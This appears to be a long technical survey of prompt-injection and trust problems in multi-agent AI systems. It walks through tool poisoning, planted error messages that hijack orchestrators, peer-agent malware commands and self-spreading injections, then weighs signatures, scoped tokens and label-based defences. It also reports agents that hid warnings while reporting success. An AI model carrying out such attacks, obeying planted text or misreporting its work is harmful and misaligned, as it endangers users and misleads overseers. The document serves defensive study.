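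Stored tasks can raise the level of a text in the same way. Some harnesses let an agent set itself a persistent goal, which they send back to it at the start of each turn until the work is finished. Others let it schedule a task for later. The agent may base the goal or task on a file it has just read, and the harness then delivers that text as a user message, perhaps days later. He et al. tested four such features in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved all 13 objectives with each feature.

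Qwen Code's goal feature works differently. It only reminds the agent that a goal exists, and the agent has to fetch the text with a tool call, so the goal comes back as a tool result.

### Tool descriptions and skills

Some third-party text has a high rank from the moment it arrives. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each MCP server provides tools, along with descriptions of what they do and how to call them. The harness adds these descriptions to the context so that the model can choose between tools. According to Bolin, Codex places them before the user's request.

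In a tool-poisoning attack, a tool's author hides instructions in the tool's description. The model reads the description whether or not it ever calls the tool, so the instructions can affect how it uses other tools. A filter that checks only tool results would miss these instructions.

Chu describes how a malicious MCP server can use such instructions to extract private data while the agent sees it as just another legitimate provider. Chu's survey of 116 papers attributes every tool-layer attack it covers to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". This roughly means that the agent gives an outside party the trust it owes to its principals.

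A misleading description can also influence permissions, because Progent's policy writer takes the list of tools as input along with the request. In a test by Fei and colleagues, an attacker registered tools whose descriptions fitted the agents' usual work. The new policy permitted the attacker's tool in 56 of 129 cases where the session summary mentioned it, and in 4 of 63 where the summary did not, apparently based on the list alone.

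In the harnesses that He and colleagues examined, the short description of an installed skill loads at the system-effective level, but its full instructions arrive as a user message when the agent uses the skill.

The rank of a project's instruction file depends on the harness. Codex loads AGENTS.md at the user level, while Kimi and OpenCode load it at the system-effective level. If a harness doesn't load the file automatically and the agent opens it with an ordinary file tool, its text stays at the tool level. A project author's instructions can therefore gain or lose authority when a user switches harnesses, even if the file hasn't changed.

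These cases also show a gap in the definition of escalation, which compares a text's level with the level at which it entered, not with the level its author was entitled to. If an agent installs a skill because a web page recommended it, the text has risen from the tool level. But if a user installs the same skill directly, the text enters at a high level and no escalation occurs, even though the same stranger wrote it. A harness that prevented every escalation would still trust the user-installed skill, as it would an email the user pasted into the chat.

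### The invoice's planted line

The false account number on the invoice is correctly labeled at first. The mail tool returns the invoice, and the harness adds it to the orchestrator's context as a tool result. At this point, a model that ranks its sources well can treat the number as a claim by whoever sent the email.

If the bookkeeper has asked the assistant to pay a batch of invoices, the context may fill up before the assistant reaches the payments, and the harness then compacts the session. The summary records that the invoice matches the purchase order, and lists the supplier's name, the amount and the account number for a payment still to be made. All of this now appears in a user message, and nothing in the summary separates the bookkeeper's request from the account number that the thief supplied.

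The orchestrator then delegates the payment to a sub-agent, with a short task that gives the amount and the account. The harness starts a new context and delivers the task as a user message. The email is not in the sub-agent's context, so the account appears to have been chosen by the user, and any instruction to be suspicious of tool results does not cover it.

The Model Spec's rule about changed bank details could still stop the payment, whatever role the task has, but only if the sub-agent can access the company's supplier records.

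## Messages from other agents

In the invoice example, the orchestrator's message to the payment sub-agent combines the bookkeeper's decision to pay, an amount that another sub-agent checked and a thief's account number, all in the orchestrator's words. An agent's message is hard to rank because it can pass on the user's request, state the sending agent's own conclusion or repeat something the agent has just read. These deserve different amounts of authority, but the receiving agent usually has only the wording to tell them apart. Knowing which agent sent the message doesn't help much, since even an honest agent can pass on text written to deceive.

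How much an agent should trust a message also depends on its relationship to the sender. Anthropic's constitution treats an orchestrator as a principal for its sub-agents, but sub-agents' reports and messages from other organisations' agents only as information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a company can neither see nor control how an error or attack spreads to it from an outside agent. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent has a card that lists its capabilities and trusted routes. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) warns that if an attacker compromises an agent that others trust too much, many of them may take in its corrupted output.

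### Orders from a peer

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would run a command that installs malware on the agent's own computer. The command came in an attacker's prompt, in a document the agent retrieved for an innocent user, or in a message from another agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models ran it from the prompt, 15 from the document and all 18 from the other agent's message. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B refused it only when it came from the document, and Llama 4 refused it from both the document and the prompt.

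The 100% figure comes from tests of models released between November 2024 and July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier version of the paper gave 82.4%, which matches 14 out of 17 models but can't be a share of 18, so the two percentages are for different sets of models.

A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the malware at least once in up to 18 attempts (six prompts, each run up to three times). This lenient rule raises all three rates, but it matters less for messages between agents, where one of the six prompts compromised every model. The most effective prompt hidden in a document compromised 14 models.

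Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trust. The only job of the agent that received the command was to carry out the instructions sent to it. It also received the command alone, whereas in the other two tests the command came with urgent, manipulative wording that may have prompted refusals. A person who sent the same bare command to the same agent might have succeeded just as often.

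A smaller test with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fits that explanation. The agents had only a tool for checking network connections, and the attacker attached a harmful command to the network address. All three models passed the command to the tool when it came from a person or a document, but none did when it came from another agent, because the receiving model kept only the address. When the agents had a file-search tool that can also run programs, all three ran the harmful command for the other agent. The available tools and the job description therefore seem to matter at least as much as who is asking. A payment sub-agent has a payment tool and expects requests to pay, so the false invoice would reach it in the conditions most favourable to the attack.

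### Reports that redirect the orchestrator

A sub-agent's reports to the orchestrator can change which agents run. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content a sub-agent returns from its status reports, such as error messages and progress notes. An orchestrator relies on the status reports to decide which agent to call next.

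In the attack that Triedman and colleagues call control-flow hijacking, a web page or file contains a fake error message that makes running the attacker's program look like a necessary step in the user's task. A sub-agent reports the error to the orchestrator, which gives the program to the agent that runs code. Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agent as a confused deputy that launders the attacker's request into a trusted agent's output.

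The researchers tested three open-source frameworks with two OpenAI and two Google models from 2024. Averaged over the models, a malicious web page got the system to run the attacker's code 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. For individual combinations, the rate ranged from 2% to 100%. Ordinary prompt injections, tested for comparison, succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the researchers asked it to directly, but systems built on it did so in 58% to 90% of the web page attacks.

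An agent's refusal did not always protect the system. In one run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a note not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them. Although the orchestrator had a correct label for the report, it then told the coding agent to run the code.

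Later work suggests that a warning may not be enough even when it reaches the orchestrator. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Their experiment differs from the malware test and covers much newer models. Each task has four sub-agents, one of which has a hidden risky goal, such as following a planted instruction. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it has to make every change through a sub-agent.

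When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness. In the OpenCode harness, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 92.0% for Kimi-K3. These are shares of a small group of runs. Mao and colleagues report that a risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction in 760 of 27,826 runs. More often, there was no contradiction. When orchestrators could choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

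The orchestrators also relied on labels showing which model family each sub-agent belonged to. With correct labels, they obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that outsiders appeared to be from the orchestrator's own family, the share rose to 74.6%. The share of tasks in which the risky response governed execution rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the examples that Mao and colleagues describe, the group of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

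The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards. A second agent is of little use if it checks the invoice only after the payment has gone out.

### Trust between agents that share information

An agent can also trust another with too much information. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had one agent hold sensitive data while another asked it for help. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needs a team's total cost for a budget. The agent with the data only has to supply the total, but may also include names and salaries.

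The researchers set the data holder's trust in the other agent, τ, to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and collected 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios. If A* is the minimum information the task needs, the over-exposure rate for a scenario S is:

OER(S, τ) = exchanges whose final output contains anything outside A* ÷ all exchanges in S at trust level τ

These are the average rates in AgentScope, the main framework they used:

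| Model | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Higher trust also helped the agents complete more tasks, which is the paradox of the title. But part of the increase in leaks follows from the design, because the trust setting controlled how readily the data holder refused or checked a request and how much detail it gave. Rates also varied by framework. At the lowest trust level, DeepSeek's rate was 0.12 in AgentScope and 0.38 in AutoGen.

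In the experiment, overtly malicious requests to the data holder, such as impersonation, had an over-exposure rate of 0.20, while urgent or out-of-scope requests reached 0.41. Xu and colleagues think the overt attacks were easier to detect. An agent that asks for a little more than it needs may therefore be a greater risk than one that impersonates an authority.

They also tried two defences. Dividing the sensitive data among several agents cut Llama's high-trust rate from 0.71 to 0.38, but raised its low-trust rate from 0.05 to 0.15, partly because the agents had to exchange more messages. Adding an agent to supervise disclosures cut Llama's high-trust rate to 0.36. For DeepSeek, the two defences reduced the high-trust rate only from 0.50 to 0.39 and 0.40, respectively.

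### How injected text spreads

Hijacking changes which agent runs next. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from propagation, in which one agent takes up content passed from another. The survey recommends recording both the content's path and the sequence of calls, since either can change without the other.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) distinguishes two degrees of infection. An agent is goal-infected if its memory preserves the attacker's goal, and fully infected if it also preserves enough of the method to spread the attack. A chain of infections can therefore die out even if every agent in it has stored the attacker's goal.

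*Mind Viruses* (2026) measured how a planted idea spreads along a chain of agents. The agents lose their chat context between sessions but keep notes in files. In each session, two agents exchange text messages. An infected agent meets several new agents, and those it infects go on to meet others. A new agent counts as infected if its files substantially reflect the planted idea and contain instructions likely to make it spread the idea when it next starts. In the paper's example, about 16% of agents were infected at the third step.

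If each contact causes infection with probability p and an infected agent meets n others, it infects np of them on average. The number of infected agents tends to grow exponentially when np is greater than 1, which requires at least seven contacts if p is 16%. This estimate assumes that p stays the same at later steps and that the contacts are not already infected. An injection that usually fails may therefore still spread through a large, well-connected network, though probably not through an orchestrator with three sub-agents.

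Prompt injections that copy themselves can be more effective in small systems. Triedman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such injections made multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

### Filtering what agents send

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defences built for single agents also work on messages between agents. Its 1,356 cases cover six multi-agent systems, with either one malicious agent or a tampered channel. All the models used were from 2024. The table shows attack success rates on coding tasks for two of the systems. Hijacking means making the system do something other than its task, disruption means spoiling its work, and exfiltration means stealing information.

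| System and attack | No defence | Trained detector | Delimiters | Repeating the task | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, hijacking | 92.8% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 8.1% |
| AutoGen, disruption | 96.4% | 99.8% | 96.7% | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| AutoGen, exfiltration | 54.0% | 36.7% | 44.2% | 60.0% | 0.2% |
| MetaGPT, hijacking | 79.4% | 91.1% | 67.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| MetaGPT, disruption | 79.6% | 86.7% | 81.8% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
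| MetaGPT, exfiltration | 60.4% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 71.6% | 9.8% |

The detector and delimiters helped little in most cases. An and colleagues explain that a malicious agent's messages often look like any other agent's and lack the telltale patterns of an injection that a person aims at a model. Repeating the task made theft more likely in both systems. An and colleagues suggest that the attacker had made the theft part of the task, so repeating the task also reinforced the theft.

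Their own defence, pruning, cuts the agent's state down to what the task requires after each step, without looking for attacks. It worked much better than the other methods against hijacking and exfiltration, but it lowered the share of tasks MetaGPT completed when not under attack from 57.8% to 44.4%. It hardly helped AutoGen against disruption, and in a third system, AgentVerse, disruption succeeded more often with pruning than without it. One likely reason is that disruptive messages are about the task, so pruning keeps them. Pruning would also keep the thief's account number, since a payment requires an account number.

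### Scoring trust from attention

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, try to judge messages from the way a model processes them. A language model contains many attention heads, components that weight the earlier tokens when processing a new one. For a message M with n tokens, let α_i be the weight that a head gives to token i from the last token of the input. The head's attention to the message is the geometric mean:

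Attn(M) = (α_1 × α_2 × … × α_n)^(1/n)

The system averages each head's result over the model's layers to get a short list of numbers. Six small classifiers use that list to estimate the probability that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any probability is above its threshold, the system blocks the message.

With agents running Llama-3.1-8B, the filter flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages and 7% to 10% of clean ones. In a group where every agent could talk to every other, an attack that intercepts and rewrites messages succeeded on physics questions 94.6% of the time without the filter and 23.5% with it. The filter was less effective against a subtler attack that plants errors through an agent's profile. In a chain of agents, this attack raised the error rate on physics questions from 41.7% to 69.3% without the filter, and from 43.8% to 51.4%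 with it.

The false alarms could be a problem in long jobs. If the filter flags 7% of clean messages, independently of one another, a job with 20 clean messages has a 77% chance of losing at least one.

The system also tracks each agent's flagged messages and removes any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the latest 20 queries. In the tests, this caught every malicious agent and no honest ones. But a fraudster may need only one false message, and an agent that sent one in 20 would stay far below the limit.

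A more basic weakness is that these scores measure the quality of a message, not whether its sender has the right to give instructions. A clear, relevant and well-written order from a sender with no authority could pass all six tests. The false account number should fail the accuracy test, but the system checks doubtful facts with a web search, which is unlikely to find a supplier's bank details.

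### Restricting calls and hiding labels

Developers can also limit which agents communicate and in what order. An and colleagues found that injected instructions spread less in CAMEL, where a critic agent reviews the other agents' work and communicates in only one direction. This is weak evidence for the design, because CAMEL completed only 14.4% of coding tasks even without an attack. The researchers attribute some of its resistance to its inability to carry out the injected instructions.

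Calling agents in a fixed order is not enough. Triedman and colleagues attacked one setup that called its agents in a set rotation, so a false error message could not change whose turn came next. The attack still succeeded 58% of the time with a web page and 77% with a local file. The agent that runs code got a turn in every rotation, whether or not the task needed it. A useful restriction has to keep that agent out of tasks that only involve reading.

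Mao and colleagues tested three changes on the orchestrator's side, using Minimax-M3 in three harnesses. Hiding the sub-agents' identity labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the score for actual harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two harnesses. Requiring a check before any change improved most measures in two harnesses but worsened most in the third, where the orchestrator often never received the safer response. The check also raised the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

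The third change kept the labels and proved to the orchestrator that they were genuine. The harm score rose in all three harnesses, including from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the labels more persuasive. A genuine label identifies the model behind a sub-agent, but that sub-agent may still be following instructions from a web page.

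## Signed messages and what a signature proves

Cryptography can produce labels that outsiders can't forge. With a message authentication code (MAC), two programs share a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. The tags won't match if anyone has changed a character or used a different key. A digital signature does the same job, but the sender signs with a private key and anyone can check the result with the matching public key.

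A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this text, but not that the holder was entitled to make the request or that nobody else influenced what it wrote.

### From the user's message to the model

The prototype that Fei and colleagues built to keep summaries out of permission policies shows how signing works in a pipeline. When a user's message arrives, the harness creates a record:

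a = (session, i, origin, text)

The counter i rises by one with each authenticated message. The origin is the channel the message came through, either the user or a tool the developer has chosen to trust. The harness computes a MAC over the whole record. When it compacts the session, a trusted program copies the authenticated messages word for word and computes a second MAC over the ordered list. A checking program, the gate, then verifies every MAC and the order and number of the messages. If any check fails, the new policy permits no tool calls.

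Language models never check tags. The policy writer receives only plain text that has passed the gate, while the agent still reads the summary.

What the tag covers determines which attacks it can stop:

| Covered by the tag | What an attacker could do if it were left out |
|---|---|
| Text | Change the amount after the user has approved a payment |
| Author | Present a document's text as the user's request |
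| Session or task | Use the approval of one payment to justify another |
| Time or order | Reuse an old approval |
| Recipient | Send the message to an agent or tool it wasn't meant for |

A list of valid messages can still mislead if one is missing, such as the user's later message cancelling a payment. When Fei and colleagues removed the check on the number of messages, the gate accepted incomplete lists in all 76 test sessions, while the full version rejected them. The full version also never forwarded a list that an attacker had added to or cut short in 608 trials of eight adaptive attacks. Checking took less than half a millisecond per request.

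The MACs are necessary only when messages pass through storage that the agent can alter. Within a single process, a simple filter that passed on the user's messages and dropped summaries gave the policy writer the same text as the gate in all 40 episodes. The filter failed when an attacker could copy old messages into a saved session or memory file.

### A genuine email from a thief

Suppose a thief takes over the supplier's email account, and the supplier's mail system signs everything sent from it. The thief sends an invoice with a different bank account number. The harness checks the signature and correctly finds that the email came unaltered from the supplier's account. The company also has good reason to accept invoices from this supplier. No cryptographic check can reveal the fraud, because the mail system signed the email with the supplier's real key. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's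 problem of two identical emails returns, because the thief's email has the same valid label as a genuine one.

A false account number can get a valid signature inside the pipeline even if no one has stolen a key. The sub-agent that compares the invoice with the purchase order may sign a report that accurately copies the thief's account number.

In their review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call authentication necessary but insufficient. They distinguish two records that a system needs when it decides on a tool call: a delegation graph, which shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph, which shows where the content came from. In the invoice case, signed delegation covers the permission to pay, which comes from the bookkeeper through the orchestrator, but not the account number, which comes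 from an email.

A signature can help enforce the rule that an invoice may set the amount but not the payee, although the company still has to make that rule.

### Signed prompts and workflows

Early proposals differed on whether the model should do the checking. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023) pointed out that a language model can't sign messages or verify signatures, and gave both jobs to an outside program called Shield. *Signed-Prompt* (2024) replaced sensitive commands from authorised users with rare strings of characters that an adjusted model would obey. Such a string works more like a password than a signature, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the message and anyone who learns it can reuse it.

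*FATH* (2024) had the model attach one authentication tag to its response to the user's instructions and a different tag to anything else. An ordinary program then extracted the authorised response. The program can check the tag reliably, but the model assigns the tags, so an injection can get its output authorised if it causes the model to assign the wrong one.

More recent designs check signatures at the tools. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, represent each prompt as:

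P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

σ is a signature over the other fields. When an agent derives a new prompt from an earlier one, the new prompt includes the text and signature of both the earlier prompt and the original request. Before a tool runs, a program running alongside it verifies the caller's signature and checks the call against the policy. The agent signs even the original request with its own key, so the signature shows that the agent recorded the text as the user's, not that the user wrote it.

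Rajagopalan and Rao protect the session's history with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and each new one includes the last:

H_{n+1} = SHA256(H_n ‖ σ_call ‖ result)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, σ_call is the signature on the tool call, and ‖ joins the pieces. Altering an old result changes every later hash, so a program can detect the change. But the chain protects whatever the tool returned, including the false invoice if a permitted call to the mail tool returned it.

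Rajagopalan and Rao's *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) signs every tool call, its arguments and the applicable policy, and has the tools sign their results. The prototype blocked every attack in 174 test cases with no false alarms, and signing and checking took about 0.2 milliseconds. Rajagopalan and Rao wrote the tests themselves, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which shares its name with the platform they describe.

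One of Rajagopalan and Rao's examples shows how much the protection depends on policies. A poisoned report causes a model to request a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature, but the tool refuses it because the policy forbids any path containing the word "credential". A payment to a thief's account looks like any other payment, so it would go through unless a policy listed the accounts the company may pay. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their signatures don't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and they consider policy writing the biggest limitation.

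*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (July 2026) proposes signing templates for the steps of a company workflow. An agent can suggest a tool call but can't create signatures, and a separate verifier rejects the call unless the template for the current step has passed its checks. This could stop an email from adding a payment step to the workflow. It would prevent a change of payee only if the signed template specified the payee.

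### Identity in the protocols agents use

Signatures can also identify an agent before it sends anything. The Agent2Agent protocol gives an agent's publisher the option of signing the agent's card, which describes what the agent can do. Another company can check that a signed card is genuine and unaltered. The card can still contain false claims, and it does not show whether a later message from that agent repeats text from a web page. Rajagopalan and Rao's version adds a signature to each message and each act of delegation.

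The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its software kits. That figure doesn't show how many tool servers check who is calling, because authorisation is optional in the current MCP specification (*Authorization*, 2026). The authorisation rules apply to servers reached over the web, while programs that run locally should take their credentials from their environment.

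For protected web servers, MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens:

1. The agent's client asks the tool server for access and learns which authorisation server is responsible for it.
2. The user approves the access there.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token for that particular tool server, with a scope such as permission to read files.
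4. The client sends the token with every request, and the tool server checks that the token is valid and meant for it.

Binding a token to one server addresses a form of the confused deputy problem. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a server might accept a token meant for a different service, or pass a token on to another service that wrongly trusts it. The specification forbids both.

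The July 2026 revision also requires clients to check the name of the authorisation server whenever a response includes one. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes this and the other changes as clarifications of established practice rather than new concepts.

An MCP token proves less than a signature on a message. It shows that a client has permission to use a server, but the client sends the same token with many requests, and the token doesn't cover their contents. If the bookkeeper has approved access to a payment server, the server receives a valid token whether the account number in the request belongs to the supplier or the thief. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, by the security vendor Tigera, notes that agent identity, authorisation of individual requests, delegation and audit remain outside the specification.

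### Permissions that shrink as they pass on

A delegation token is a signed record of what one party lets another do on its behalf. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, it names both parties, sets limits and has an expiry date. Each policy has a set of allowed resources A, a set of denied resources D and other constraints C, such as a maximum amount. Combining policies 1 and 2 gives:

A = A₁ ∩ A₂, D = D₁ ∪ D₂, C = the stricter of C₁ and C₂

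An action must therefore be on both allowed lists and on neither denied list. Suppose the bookkeeper lets the orchestrator pay a batch of invoices of up to $20,000 each, and the orchestrator lets a payment agent pay one invoice of up to $8,000. If the payment tool enforces the token, no text the payment agent reads can raise its $8,000 limit.

Rajagopalan and Rao define the delegated scope as the overlap between what the delegator grants and what the recipient already possesses. On its own, this definition would let an orchestrator that isn't allowed to pay new suppliers authorise a payment agent that is allowed to pay them. They prevent this with a separate rule that nobody may grant more than they received. Their system also treats a missing policy as imposing no limits, so a company that forgets to write one gets less protection, and the system doesn't report an error.

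*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes ways to end delegated authority. One scheme limits how many operations an agent can perform after its permission is withdrawn, because a fast agent could perform many operations within a time limit. Another makes a sub-agent's credentials expire shortly after its parent agent stops running.

An MCP client's permissions can grow during a job. If a server refuses a request because the token's scope is too narrow, the client should ask for a new token that covers both the scopes it requested before and the ones it now needs. This saves the user from repeated approval screens, but a long-running agent may collect permissions that its current step doesn't require.

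Shrinking permissions also allow wrong actions that stay within the limits. *Always-On Agents* notes that they don't help if poisoned memory leads an agent to use an authorised tool that is wrong for the context. For example, a token that authorises one payment of up to $8,000 can be used to pay a thief unless it names the payee.

### When an agent rewrites the text

A signature covers exact characters, so it isn't valid for a paraphrase. If the bookkeeper signs "Pay the March invoice if it matches the order" and an agent shortens this to "Pay the March invoice", her signature no longer matches. That is desirable here, since the agent dropped a condition. But a faithful paraphrase would fail too, because the check doesn't test meaning. If an agent combines her request with an email in a summary, neither author's signature is valid for the summary.

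The summarising agent can sign its summary, but the signature shows only which agent wrote it. Fei and colleagues therefore keep the user's original words beside the summary. Rajagopalan and Rao attach the original request to each new prompt so that a language model can score how far that prompt has drifted from the request. They treat the score as advisory, and it again depends on a model's judgement.

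Another approach is to record a text's origin outside the text and keep that record through every rewrite. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies this to the notes that agents save between sessions.

### Authority bound to origin

In Louck's prototype, a monitor program assigns each note an origin when the agent saves it. The origin depends only on the channel the text came through, not its content. Anything derived from an untrusted note is also untrusted, however the agent rewords it, and so is a trusted tool's output if any of its inputs was untrusted.

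An untrusted value can affect a payment or other consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that specific action. The approval is a single-use token covering the tool, the value, the amount, a random number and the time, so nobody can swap the payee after the user has agreed.

Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to a note x, where untrusted ranks below agent and agent below trusted. Louck calls a defence non-malleable if:

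D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every note x and every transformation τ available to the attacker

A note should not gain authority through any of three transformations: the agent summarises the attacker's text in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants several texts that seem to confirm one another.

Louck wrote a formal model of the design and used a program to explore every state the model could reach with three memory slots, up to two sessions and two required confirmations. None of the 3,270 reachable states broke the security rule. When authority depended instead on a note's content, or on links to its sources that an attacker could break, the program found a successful attack. The program also checked that no single step from a safe state leads to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand, without a machine-checked proof, that this result extends to any number of notes and sessions.

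Louck then compared the prototype with simplified versions of other defences on eight models, mostly from 2025:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Disguised attacks that succeed | Legitimate actions allowed, with confirmation from trusted sources | Legitimate actions run automatically, without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
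| Tracing links to sources | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking labels within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority bound to origin | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The disguised attacks used the three transformations. The zeros for the origin-bound design are unsurprising, because ordinary code refuses exactly the actions the attacks require. The result for tracking labels within one session also follows largely from the assumption in the set-up that such systems trust whatever is already in memory.

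A test with Mem0, a commercially used memory system, is more informative because Mem0 rewrites the notes it stores. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes. With Louck's monitor, none succeeded, and the agent could still take 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without the monitor. Rewriting the notes did not remove the labels because the monitor kept them in its own record.

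All these guarantees assume that the monitor assigns the correct origin. For the hijacked supplier account, the outcome depends on how the company classifies signed emails from suppliers. If it treats them as untrusted, the new account number needs two confirmations, perhaps from the company's supplier records and the bank. Neither would confirm the thief's account, so the payment would stop until the bookkeeper approved it.

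If the company counts authenticated supplier emails as a trusted source, the payment goes through. Louck argues that requiring two confirmations limits the damage from a single compromised channel. But the published algorithm requires them only for untrusted values, and the monitor would have labelled this value trusted.

A genuine change of bank details would also lack confirmation at first, so the bookkeeper would sometimes have to approve one herself. If she relies on the same email, the thief can deceive her as well. She needs to check with the supplier another way, for example by calling a phone number already in the company's records.

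## Tracking untrusted influence with labels

Louck's monitor treats anything derived from an untrusted note as untrusted. Computer scientists have studied such rules since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. The hard part is choosing a label for a model's output when the model has read many texts at once.

### The lattice and the join

Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model gives labels an order, written ⊑, and a join, written ⊔. If a ⊑ b, information labelled a may flow to a place labelled b. The join a ⊔ b is the lowest label at or above both a and b. The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. This order allows trusted text to go into an untrusted document but keeps untrusted text out of a trusted one. The join of two labels is U if either is U, and T otherwise.

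Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from the same decade, applies this order to running programs. In its strict form, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. An agent that has to read email needs a looser form, which lets the program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read.

For a context C that contains the messages m₁ to mₙ, the rule is:

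label(C) = label(m₁) ⊔ label(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ)

label(output) = label(C)

Each tool has a policy that sets the highest label it accepts, and an ordinary program runs a call only if label(call) ⊑ policy(tool).

The second equation is pessimistic, since most of the model's input may have had no effect on its output. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, the only safe assumption is that an output carries the labels of all its inputs.

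Labels can hold more detail than T and U. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes integrity labels that list everyone who may have written a text. The join is then the union of the lists, because anyone on either list may have influenced a text that combines both sources. Confidentiality labels can list the permitted readers instead, and their join keeps only the people who may read both sources. Some systems use sets of permissions as labels.

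### The invoice under the basic rule

In the invoice example, the bookkeeper's request and the purchase order are trusted and the invoice is untrusted. Before the assistant opens the invoice, the assistant's context has the label T ⊔ T = T. Afterwards the label is T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U, and everything the model writes from then on is untrusted, including the payment call. The payment tool accepts only T, so the program refuses the call. If a sub-agent reads the invoice instead, its report carries the label U into the orchestrator's context, and the program still refuses the call.

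The thief gets nothing, even if the false account number deceives the model. An adaptive attacker does no better, because no choice of words changes the label. But the assistant also can't pay an honest supplier's invoice once it has read it. Even if it takes the account number from the company's own records, the call still comes from a context that contains the invoice.

### Hiding untrusted values

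Costa and colleagues designed FIDES, now an experimental Microsoft feature, to avoid this problem. Its planner is an ordinary program that decides after each message whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. The planner gives every message, tool call and argument an integrity label and a confidentiality label.

When a tool returns a value whose label would raise the context's label, the planner stores the value in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the same result stay visible. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the planner inserts the real value with its original label. A call can therefore be trusted while one of its arguments is not, and a tool's policy can treat the two differently. For example, a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body.

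Sometimes the agent has to know what a variable contains. The planner can reveal the value, but the context then takes on its label. It can also send the variable to a second model that has no tools, an idea from Willison's Dual LLM pattern, and restrict the form of the answer. FIDES adds the form of the answer to its label, in the order:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction. A developer may therefore use a limited form of endorsement, which allows consequential actions after the agent has seen an untrusted yes or no but forbids them after it has seen untrusted free text.

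With suitable policies, FIDES could handle the invoice as follows:

1. The mail tool returns the invoice, and the planner hides the amount and the account number in variables.
2. The isolated model compares the invoice with the purchase order and answers yes or no.
3. The planner reveals the answer to the main model.
4. The main model proposes a payment to the account in the company's supplier records, using the variable for the amount.
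5. The payment tool's policy requires a trusted payee, accepts an untrusted amount and tolerates the one revealed bit.

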